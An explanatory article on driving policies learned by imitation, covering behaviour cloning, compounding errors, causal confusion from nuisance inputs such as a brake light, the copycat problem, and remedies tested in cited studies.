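# Causal confusion and inherited traffic violations in driving policies learned by imitation

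## How does a car learn to drive by imitation, and in what two ways can it go wrong?

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from records of someone else doing it. In self-driving cars, this replaces most hand-written instructions, such as "if the light is red, stop at the line". Engineers fit a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, to recordings of driving until its output resembles what the recorded driver did. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard approach for end-to-end driving, in which one trained system turns sensor data into a path or controls with few or no hand-written driving rules.

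A car trained by imitation can copy a driver poorly because it has learned to rely on a cue that accompanies that driver's decisions but doesn't cause them. It can also copy the driver accurately, including the speeding and rolling stops. The two faults can look identical to an onlooker, but they need different remedies.

### Copying recorded driving

The simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. An expert drives and the car keeps a log. The expert is usually a person, though in a simulator it is often a program. Each moment of the log supplies a pair. One half is the observation, o: camera images, the car's own speed, often a navigation instruction such as "turn left". The other half is the action, a: what the expert did with the steering, throttle and brake at that moment. The policy, π, is the function that turns an observation into an action, and θ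 stands for all the adjustable numbers inside it. Training searches for the θ that makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

N is the number of recorded pairs, and Σᵢ means a sum over all pairs, from i = 1 to N. The term π(oᵢ; θ) is the policy's action for observation i, aᵢ is the action the expert took, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A common choice for ℓ is the squared difference. If the expert turned the wheel 2 degrees and the policy outputs 5, that pair adds 9 to the sum.

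The imitation objective has no term for collisions, comfort or the law. As Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) state in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, such an objective measures agreement with demonstrations and does not in itself assess compliance with traffic rules.

Many current systems predict a path instead of a steering angle, but the principle of the loss is the same. The policy designed by Sudhakar and colleagues plans the next five seconds of driving. Its training target is the route the expert went on to drive, stored as 50 small displacements a tenth of a second apart.

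### From ALVINN to production cars

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behaviour cloning back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The first well-known car to use it was a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units to turn a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser range image into a direction of travel. The training data were 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road, and included no human driving. The network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

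The next method used human demonstrations. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes how a person drove for about five minutes while the network trained on the live camera picture and the person's steering. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

A quarter of a century later, the chip maker NVIDIA repeated the exercise with a much larger network. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained the network on about 72 hours of human driving, using a squared-error loss on steering. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. In an earlier project of the same kind, a radio-controlled car drove about 20 metres between crashes in a junk-filled alley.

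End-to-end systems have since reached the market. Tesla and the British company Wayve both build their driving on end-to-end learning, while Waymo combines it with rules and maps and says that end-to-end models alone "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" (TimesLIVE, *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers*, 2026). Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in September 2026, with drivers still on board (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026). In the same month, Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal to put Wayve's software in its cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026).

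The main reason to train a car on human driving is that there is so much of it. Cars on the road produce recordings every day, and each recording is already labelled with what the driver did. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) add in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that a company can train safely offline on these logs, whereas reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score) typically needs millions of attempts. Engineers also struggle to write rules for situations they have not thought of, which is Wayve's main argument against hand-written driving logic. Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping them.

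However, Codevilla and colleagues found that performance could get worse as they added demonstrations, because most recorded driving is uneventful and examples of common behaviours accumulated faster than examples of rare ones.

### Why a small error rate is not enough

A driving policy's action at one moment helps determine what the camera records a moment later. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next picture is taken from slightly too far left. This differs from a program that labels photographs, where mislabeling one photograph has no effect on the next.

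A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so a network trained on recordings of human driving never sees how to get back there. Pomerleau noticed this problem as soon as people supplied the training data. To fix it, he made 14 sideways-shifted copies of each camera image and corrected the steering label on every copy. Bojarski and colleagues did much the same with two extra cameras and digitally altered views, and remarked that without such examples the car would slowly drift off the road.

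This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy creates when it drives is called distribution shift. Some papers, including *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), call it "covariate shift".

It also divides tests of a policy into two kinds. Open-loop evaluation scores the policy's predictions against recorded driving without letting it drive. A typical score is the average distance between the path the policy proposes and the path the human took. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Bojarski and colleagues built an early closed-loop test from ordinary video. Their software shifted each recorded frame to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the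 software counted an intervention and put the car back. Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, weather, traffic and pedestrians, although *LaWanle* (2026) leaves it out on the grounds that its game-engine images and few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). They can also give a good plan a low score because it differs from the one the human chose. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. However, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a Waymo result that, within one family of network designs, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow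 a power law as data and computing power grow. That favours companies with large fleets. The relationship does not hold across different designs.

Theory puts a figure on how bad the accumulation can get. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each moment carries a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write J for the expected total cost of a drive. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the guarantee for behaviour cloning as

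J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If a drive lasts 100 seconds with 10 decisions a second, then T = 1,000. If the policy departs from the expert once in a thousand decisions, then ε = 0.001, and the bound on the extra cost is T²ε = 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so the cost of the whole drive can never exceed 1,000 anyway. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, even though the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. Guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 1 would require an error rate of one in a million.

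The T² term arises because an error can affect every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. The chance that the first error falls on step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the policy fails at every step from then on, it loses T − t + 1 steps. Summed over t, the expected loss is at most on the order of T²ε, or T if that is smaller. With the numbers above, it is about 368 steps out of 1,000. It would be one step if each error affected only the step on which it occurred.

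This bound describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that it is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, but an ordinary road need not be one of them, since a car that drifts ten centimetres can usually recover. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that if the policy is trained with the logarithmic loss instead, the extra cost need only grow in proportion to T, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy can represent the expert exactly. Human drivers fit the first condition poorly, and the same paper shows that the quadratic dependence can return for experts whose choices vary at random. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems with continuous actions, such as steering, in which the error grows exponentially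 with the length of the drive. None of these results predicts how often a particular car will crash, but they explain why a low error on recorded driving is weak evidence of safe driving. They also explain why Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into.

### Copying badly and copying a fault

Imagine a learned car that goes through a stop sign without stopping.

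A possible explanation is that the policy learned to use falling speed as its cue to brake. In the recordings, the car is already slowing by the time it is close to the stop sign, so falling speed predicts braking more reliably than a small red octagon at the edge of the picture. When the policy drives on its own and is a moment late to brake, the speed is not falling, so the cue never appears and the car continues across the junction, where the expert would have stopped.

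Here, falling speed is a nuisance correlate, an input that accompanies the expert's action in the data without causing it. Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy fails because it relies on such inputs instead of the causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues define it as "misidentifying the causes of expert actions". A common form is the copycat problem, in which the policy infers its own previous action from its inputs and repeats it.

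Another possible explanation is that the people who supplied the recordings seldom stop completely at quiet junctions. They roll through at walking pace, and the policy accurately copies them. In that case, the policy has an inherited violation, which is a breach of traffic law that it commits because its demonstrators committed it.

Causal confusion would disappear if the policy matched the expert perfectly in every situation it gets itself into while driving, not only in the recorded ones. An inherited violation would remain, and closer imitation may even make it more regular. The same distinction appears in the bound. If the cost counts traffic offences, J(expert) includes the expert's own offences, and copying errors add to them through T²ε. Reducing the error rate to zero removes T²ε but leaves J(expert) unchanged.

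Open-loop evaluation can miss both faults. The misleading cue is still present in held-out recordings, so the confused policy scores well. A policy that rolls through stop signs is scored as correct when the recorded driver did the same.

A "yes" does not prove causal confusion, because the policy may have had too few examples. Sudhakar and colleagues observe that if hard braking makes up, say, 2% of the recorded frames, it has little influence on an averaged loss, and a policy can brake late for that reason alone.

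The design of an experiment can sometimes rule out an inherited violation. Codevilla and colleagues took their demonstrations from a program in CARLA that always obeyed the rules of the road, so a policy trained on them that runs a red light cannot have copied that from the demonstrations. In other experiments, the source of a violation is harder to determine. Dagda and colleagues also cloned a program in CARLA, and scored the resulting policy on about 3,600 held-out images against a speed check derived from the British Highway Code. The policy passed every time in clear weather but only 43.6% of the time on icy roads, which they attribute to demonstrations that did not always comply themselves. The same policy never began to slow when it had to give way to pedestrians. They treat this as something that supervised training failed to teach, but the expert they describe reacts to red lights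 and to obstacles ahead, and may not have slowed early for pedestrians either. Running the expert's recorded actions through the same checker would help to decide between the two explanations.

The test is harder to apply to human experts, because nobody can ask the recorded driver what he or she would have done in a situation that only the policy reached. As a workable substitute, *DriveZero* (2026) counts a red-light violation against the policy only in scenes where the recorded human complied. This excludes the most obvious cases of copying. However, it can still count violations that the policy learned from other drivers in other scenes, and it drops any scene where the human ran the light, even if the policy would have run it for a reason other than copying.

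## Why can more information make an imitation-learned driver worse?

An extra input can lower a cloned policy's error on recorded driving and still make the policy drive worse. The best-known illustration comes from de Haan and colleagues, who describe two policies with the same network design. One receives a camera image showing the windscreen and dashboard, including a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both policies fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

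Some invented numbers show how this thought experiment works. Suppose a car logs one minute of driving at 10 frames a second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because a pedestrian has stepped out. The log has 600 frames, and the driver is braking in 30 of them. The light in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. The rule matches the driver on the other 598 frames, or 99.7% of the log.

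When the rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the car does not brake and the light stays off. The car therefore never brakes. One of the rule's two errors was on the decision to start braking. That was the only decision that mattered to the pedestrian, but the loss gives it the same weight as any other frame.

### Observing an input and setting it

De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, Xᵗ is the policy's input at time t, split into features such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the brake light, and Aᵗ is the expert's action. Arrows run from the previous input and action, Xᵗ⁻¹ and Aᵗ⁻¹, to the features of the present input, because the pedestrian is close to where she was a moment ago and the light is on if the driver was braking. Only some of these features have an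 arrow to Aᵗ. The pedestrian's position has one because the driver brakes for her, but the brake light does not affect the driver's action. The light and the action are still correlated in the recordings because both depend on the same earlier moment, when a pedestrian was in the road and the driver was braking. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the road hazard in this example as a hidden confounder that makes the driver brake and turns on the brake indicator light. De Haan and colleagues assume that the policy's input includes the true cause. If the camera cannot see the pedestrian, that assumption fails, and selecting among the inputs cannot recover the cause.

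The graph makes precise the difference between observing an input and intervening on it. p(A | X) is the probability of an action when the input happens to be X. In the invented log, the driver brakes in 29 of the 30 frames that show the light on, so p(brake | light on) is 97%. With the light off, it is 1 in 570, or about 0.2%. p(A | do(X)) is the probability of the action when somebody sets the input to X, regardless of what would normally determine it. If a mechanic rewired the light so that a coin toss turned it on or off, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians, so the probability of braking would be 5% whether the light was on or off. In the graph, the rewiring deletes the arrows that lead into the light, leaving only the light's own effect on braking, which is zero.

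A policy that takes over the car has much the same effect as the mechanic. The light now depends on the policy's earlier actions instead of the expert's, which breaks its old connection with pedestrians. A pedestrian in the road is still just as good a reason to brake. Behaviour cloning estimates p(A | X), but a policy needs p(A | do(X)) to handle situations created by its own actions.

De Haan and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can give the right p(A | do(X)) for every input only if its causal graph has the right arrows into the action. Intervening on the inputs removes the arrows into them, so only inputs with an arrow to the action are still related to it. Two models that give the same probabilities under every intervention must therefore have the same arrows into the action. Other researchers object that the underlying fault is a lack of data from the right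 situations, not a causal mistake.

Recordings alone do not generally reveal which inputs cause the driver's actions. A standard statistical test checks whether an input helps predict the action once the previous input and action are known. The brake light does not help, but the pedestrian may not help either if her position follows exactly from where she was a moment before. De Haan and colleagues tried the test on MountainCar, a toy task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They added the previous action as a nuisance input. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance input carried 0.65. Given the previous moment, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance input. The test would have found no causes, and the nuisance input scored slightly higher than both true causes.

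*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) applies the same argument to current systems. If a misleading cue accompanies the expert's action in every environment, comparing environments will not reveal that the cue is misleading, and neither will measuring how strongly the planner reacts when the cue changes.

### Evidence that extra inputs do harm

Engineers predicted the problem before anyone measured it. DAVE, a half-metre radio-controlled truck that drove through a junk-filled alley, had two cameras and a network trained on a person's remote steering. According to Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the team planned to feed the network two consecutive frames so that it could use motion, but dropped the plan because two frames reveal how sharply the truck is already turning. People steer smoothly,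 so the current rate of turn nearly always predicts the next steering angle well. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005), LeCun, Muller and colleagues predicted that a network trained on several frames would just continue the current turn, and that the robot "would simply turn in circles".

LeCun and colleagues offer the circles as a reason for using single frames, not as the result of a trial, so De Haan and colleagues overstate the evidence when they list DAVE among the cases in which history made a cloned policy worse. LeCun and colleagues did find that a poor score on recordings can go with tolerable driving. Their single-frame network disagreed with the human driver about whether to go left, right or straight on in 35.8% of test frames, but they judged that it would have steered clear of nearly all the obstacles. Many of the disagreements were harmless, such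 as passing a tree on the other side.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) made a direct comparison in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a policy to imitate the navigation program of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames. The policy received the windscreen view and an overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians that software had derived from it. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed the path the car had just taken. Each policy then drove ten times at each of eight places that were not in the training data, for about ten minutes of game time. If the car stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

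| Overhead picture | Past path shown | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at top | No | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at top | Yes | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 236 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 97 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

The prediction error, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action on held-out recordings. A fall from 0.989 to 0.834 means that the geometric mean of this probability rose from about 37% to about 43%. Adding the past path therefore improved the policy's predictions of the expert but made its driving worse, regardless of how the picture was oriented. All four policies copied the same program, so faults in that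 program cannot explain the extra collisions.

The individual figures warrant some caution. The paper gives no unit for the distance, which is presumably in metres. But 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would mean one every 77 metres, not every 269, so the two averages must weight the runs differently. The results also varied widely between runs, with collisions at 6.49 plus or minus 5.72. The argument relies on every driving measure having got worse in both versions of the picture.

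Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues interpreted it as causal confusion. The experiment cannot settle which description is better, because it does not show what the policy took from the path. When Wang and colleagues added a road map instead, the distance between interventions fell from 269 to 219, but the prediction error rose slightly. Extra information can evidently make driving somewhat worse without improving predictions on recordings.

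De Haan and colleagues deliberately added a misleading input, the expert's previous action, to five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned each task by trial and error. For each task, the researchers trained two policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations, but only one policy received the previous action. In the Atari games, that policy saw the action as a small symbol in the corner of the screen, while the other saw the ordinary screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, it received the action as an extra number, while the other received random noise in its place.

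The symbol covers nothing important, so a network could ignore it without losing anything. In Pong, the policy with the symbol had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but lost its games. The preprint that de Haan and colleagues released in May 2019 reports that it scored −4.0 on average, compared with 15.0 for the policy with the ordinary screen, on a scale from −21 to 21. Across the five tasks, policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never did as well.

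Misleading inputs can occur without an experimenter adding them, as with the score shown on an ordinary Pong screen. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found that a policy trained on ordinary screens did badly when they masked the score, whereas a policy trained with the score masked could play on either screen. They also found that, in a version of Pong where the player's previous action was added to the screen, accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not track how well the policy played. An engineer who chose the network with the most accurate predictions could therefore choose one that played worse than the others.

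In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew a red circle as a mock brake light on each frame from the CARLA driving simulator, next to arrows showing the previous steering and throttle. They used the altered frames to test whether a training method resists such cues. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap between good open-loop scores and poor closed-loop driving in end-to-end systems to causal confusion. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, since ordinary accumulating errors would also produce one. A comparison with and without the suspect input, like the one in Grand Theft Auto, is much more informative.

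### Searching for the inputs that matter

If the harm comes from relying on the wrong inputs, the natural fix is to find the right ones and hide the rest. But n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a billion for the 30 numbers that de Haan and colleagues used to describe a Pong screen. Training a separate policy for each subset is impractical, so they trained one network that can act as the policy for any subset.

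Let G be a list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each input that the policy may use. The policy for that subset is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here f is the network, and X ⊙ G multiplies each input by its 0 or 1 in G, which blanks out the inputs outside the subset. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a blanked input from one whose value is actually zero. During training, each example gets a new random G, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. The researchers can then choose any subset by setting G, without retraining the network.

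The network alone is not enough to identify the right subset, because subsets that include the brake light fit the demonstrations very well. Identifying it requires an intervention, and de Haan and colleagues propose two ways to intervene.

The simpler way is to test the policies by running them. The program picks a subset G of the inputs, runs π_G for one full episode, and records the total reward. It then fits a linear regression to all the episodes so far, which gives each input a weight according to whether including it tends to raise or lower the reward. The program draws the next subset at random, with the probability of G proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where w is the vector of weights and ⟨w, G⟩ is the sum of the weights of the inputs in G. If episodes go badly whenever the policy uses the brake light, the brake light's weight falls and later subsets tend to leave it out. Because the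 method estimates n weights instead of scoring 2ⁿ subsets, a modest number of episodes can be enough. However, it needs a reward, which recorded driving does not contain.

The alternative is to ask the expert. The program first collects situations by letting a mixture of the policies act. It then asks the expert what to do only in the situations where different subsets lead to the most different actions. In a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, for example, policies that rely on the light would drive on and policies that rely on the pedestrian would brake, so a single answer counts against many subsets at once. The search then proceeds as before, using agreement with the expert instead of reward.

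All of this assumes that each input represents one thing, which a single pixel does not. For the games, de Haan and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network, a β-VAE, to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers from which it could redraw the picture. The training favors numbers that each represent a separate feature, such as the height of a paddle.

### How well the search works

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies closed most of the gap within tens of episodes, and the search ended on the true causes. For the games, the preprint gives these rewards after 1,000 episodes:

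| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Screen with previous action | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary screen, compressed | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Screen with previous action, compressed | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| The same, with dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| The same, with search by running policies | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The search is best compared with the third row, because compression alone lowers performance somewhat. The search almost matches that row in Pong and closes about half the gap in Enduro. It exceeds that row in UpNDown, possibly because a search for reward also discards other inputs that do not help. To check what the search had rejected in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced those inputs with random numbers and redrew the screen. The symbol changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

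Dropout, a less demanding alternative to the search, blanks inputs at random during training but uses all of them when the policy acts. It improved performance in UpNDown, made no difference in Enduro and reduced performance in Pong. On MountainCar and Hopper, it did better than no remedy but clearly worse than the search.

De Haan and colleagues compared their expert-query method with DAgger, which also asks an expert for labels. On MountainCar and Hopper, their method earned more reward than DAgger from the same small number of queries. DAgger caught up, but only after hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The comparison shows that their method needed fewer queries on these tasks, but not that DAgger fails to cure causal confusion.

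They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the policy acts in the environment and is trained until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL did about equally well with and without the planted input, as one might expect, since the policy is trained on the results of its own actions. But it needed about 1,500 episodes, and in the Atari games it never did better than chance.

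In the games, asking the expert did not work at all. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This is a problem for driving, where it is easier to find an expert than a safe way to run bad policies. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the paper, doubted that either kind of intervention would transfer easily to the real world. One pointed out that running an unproven policy could be dangerous, and that a person shown an isolated situation may not know what they would have done in it.

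The need for cleanly separated inputs is another obstacle. De Haan and colleagues tested how much it mattered by scrambling the three MountainCar inputs so that each became a blend of all three. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search ran policies, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. In the car, if every input mixes information about the pedestrian and the brake light, no subset of inputs keeps one and drops the other. A street scene is far harder to separate than three blended numbers.

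Park and colleagues later tried the method on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the network trained on random subsets without the search had a median score of 36.2%, against 44.1% for plain behaviour cloning. The search is the step meant to make the method work, but they report that adding it improved the scores only slightly. They suggest that the compression may be the cause, since it is hard to learn well-separated features from images. Dropout worked better than it had for de Haan and colleagues, raising the Pong score from 3.2 to 10.2, although Park and colleagues applied it inside the image network and not to a compressed screen. The remedy's good results on three games do not seem to carry over to games in general, and de Haan and colleagues had left realistic driving for future work.

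Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the lesson was simply to keep past actions out of the input. The DAVE team did this by using single frames, but they lost the motion cues that help to pick out nearby obstacles. That loss matters more for a car in traffic, because a single frame does not show whether the van ahead is pulling away or stopping. Several frames do, but they also show the car's own recent actions.

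## Why does a cloned driver repeat its last action, and can recorded data alone cure it?

A policy that receives only the newest camera frame has no information about how other traffic is moving or, without a speed reading, how fast its own car is going. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained such a policy in CARLA. Its most common failure was to keep accelerating on straight roads, and it completed only about 13 of 100 routes in dense traffic. Older frames can also show things that the newest one doesn't, such as a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a parked car.

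With seven frames instead of one, the policy completed about 34 routes, but now it often stopped at a traffic light and stayed there until time ran out. This new failure occurred because the policy had learned to repeat its previous action, which it could infer from the extra frames.

### A rule that is right 398 times out of 399

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 10 seconds. The log has 10 frames a second, or 400 in total, and the only actions are "stop" and "go". A policy could predict the driver's action on every frame after the first by repeating the previous action. It would get 398 of these 399 predictions right and miss only the frame where the driver sets off after the light has turned green.

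If this rule controls a car waiting at the light, the previous action is "stop", so every action after it is "stop" too. The car never moves, even though the rule matches the driver's action 99.7% of the time.

Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They proposed that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Ordinary driving meets both conditions. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports how much the action changes from frame to frame in CARLA100, a public dataset of 100 hours of driving by a program. Steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, and the squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames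 and reached 0.1 in only 9%.

A policy that watched the traffic light could get all 399 predictions right, so the recordings do not force a network to copy. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* why training may not find such a policy. A traffic light covers few pixels, so even the best light-watching policy that training can find might misread 1% of frames. It would then make about four mistakes where copying makes one, and the loss would favour copying. In general, the loss favours copying when the share of frames on which the action changes unexpectedly is smaller than the error rate of the policy that would drive best. They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, but it implies that smoother driving and harder images should both make the problem worse.

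### Measuring the copying

If a clone repeats its own actions, they should be easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's are from theirs. In 2020, Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The experts were programs that had learned by trial and error with full information about the robot's state. The clones received only the joint positions at two successive moments, so they had to infer speeds from the difference. The researchers trained a small network for each expert and each clone to predict each action from the previous nine, then measured its error on new runs.

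| Robot | Expert's error divided by clone's | Clone's reward | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 820 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −64 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 5.4 | 592 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 293 | 1,780 |
| Ant | 10.5 | 1,750 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 565 | 4,963 |

The clone's actions were more predictable in every task, and its visible behaviour was consistent with this. One Walker2D clone, a two-legged walker, kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from rest.

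Wen and colleagues also report that the more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned. Six tasks are weak evidence for that, and Ant doesn't fit the pattern, since its clone earned three-quarters of the expert's reward despite a ratio above 10. A clone's actions can also be predictable without copying. A clone trained on squared error tends towards the average of the expert's choices, which smooths out random variation and would by itself make the clone easier to predict.

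The same experiment shows why comparing a policy with and without history can miss the problem. In five of the six tasks, clones given two observations scored higher than clones given one, even though copying the last action cancelled part of the benefit of history.

Wen and colleagues repeated the test in CARLA in 2021 and found the same result for driving. The prediction error was 0.0160 for the expert and 0.0097 for a clone given several frames. It fell to 0.0074 when they also withheld the car's speed, so that the clone had to infer it from the frames.

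Chuang and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the policy's input. In recorded cases where the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, they replaced all the older frames with copies of the newest one. The road ahead looked the same, but the car now appeared to have been standing still. The plain clone switched to "stop" in 40.9% of cases, even with no red light or obstacle ahead. Averaging cannot explain that result, because the same trained policy made both decisions. Some switches could have another cause, since the copied frames also make the surrounding traffic appear stationary.

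### Hiding past motion and disturbing the path

Waymo encountered the problem before it had this name. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a set of overhead pictures drawn by other software, rather than camera images. These showed the road map, the traffic lights, nearby vehicles, the intended route, and a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the last eight seconds. They warn that a network can "cheat" by extending the trail, as in the earlier example of a car that stops at a stop sign only if it is already slowing.

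To remedy this, they erased the trail of the car's past positions in half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. In those examples, the network has to predict the driver's next action from other information. The overhead format makes the trail easy to erase because it is a separate picture, so the recent movement of other vehicles remains in the input. Camera frames don't separate the car's own past motion from the movement of other vehicles in this way.

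They also altered the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path fixed, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the three points. This gave the policy examples of a car that had strayed and was returning. Extending the past motion is often wrong in these examples, so they probably discourage copying as well as drift. Each had a tenth of the weight of a real example in training, so that the policy would not learn to swerve. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, and extra penalties in the loss taught the policy to avoid both.

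Bansal and colleagues compared five versions in simulation. The basic version, which had the erased trails but none of the other additions, stopped correctly at stop signs and red lights, but it recovered in none of the 20 trials that started the car off-centre on the approach to a bend. Every version trained on altered paths recovered in at least half, and two recovered in all 20. Most versions hit a parked car about half the time. The final version, which also had the penalties and ignored the human's path in a random half of the examples, hit it in 10% of trials. Yet the basic version had a lower error than the final version on 10,000 recorded test examples.

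The effect of erasing the trail remains unclear because all five versions in the comparison used this method, leaving no policy with the full trail to compare them with. The team had also removed long stationary periods from the training data, which eliminated many of the frames where copying the previous "stop" gives the right action. A separate check is more informative. The final version behaved correctly in 20 scenes both with a stop sign drawn in and with the sign left out, so that policy, at least, was responding to the sign.

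The method did poorly when Wen and colleagues applied it to inputs without a separate trail. They randomly blanked parts of the older observation on the six robots, and the resulting clones earned less reward than plain clones in five tasks. On Walker2D, they earned 283, compared with 592 for plain clones.

### Removing the previous action with an adversary

In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the older observation but tries to remove its information about the previous action. It uses three networks. An encoder turns the observations into a list of numbers, e, called features. A decoder, F, predicts the present action aₜ from the features. An adversary, D, learns to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the same features, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

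The previous action is nearly always the same as the present one, so features that reveal nothing about the previous action also reveal little about what to do now. Wen and colleagues therefore use a target-conditioned adversary, which is given the present action as well as the features. At the red light, an adversary given the present action "stop" can already predict that the previous one was "stop". The features help it only if they reveal something about the past that the present action does not, so the encoder is trained to remove only that extra information.

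Averaged over the demonstrations, the full objective is

V = ℓ(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·ℓ(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here ℓ is a prediction error, such as the squared difference. The encoder and decoder learn to make V small, and the adversary learns to make it large.

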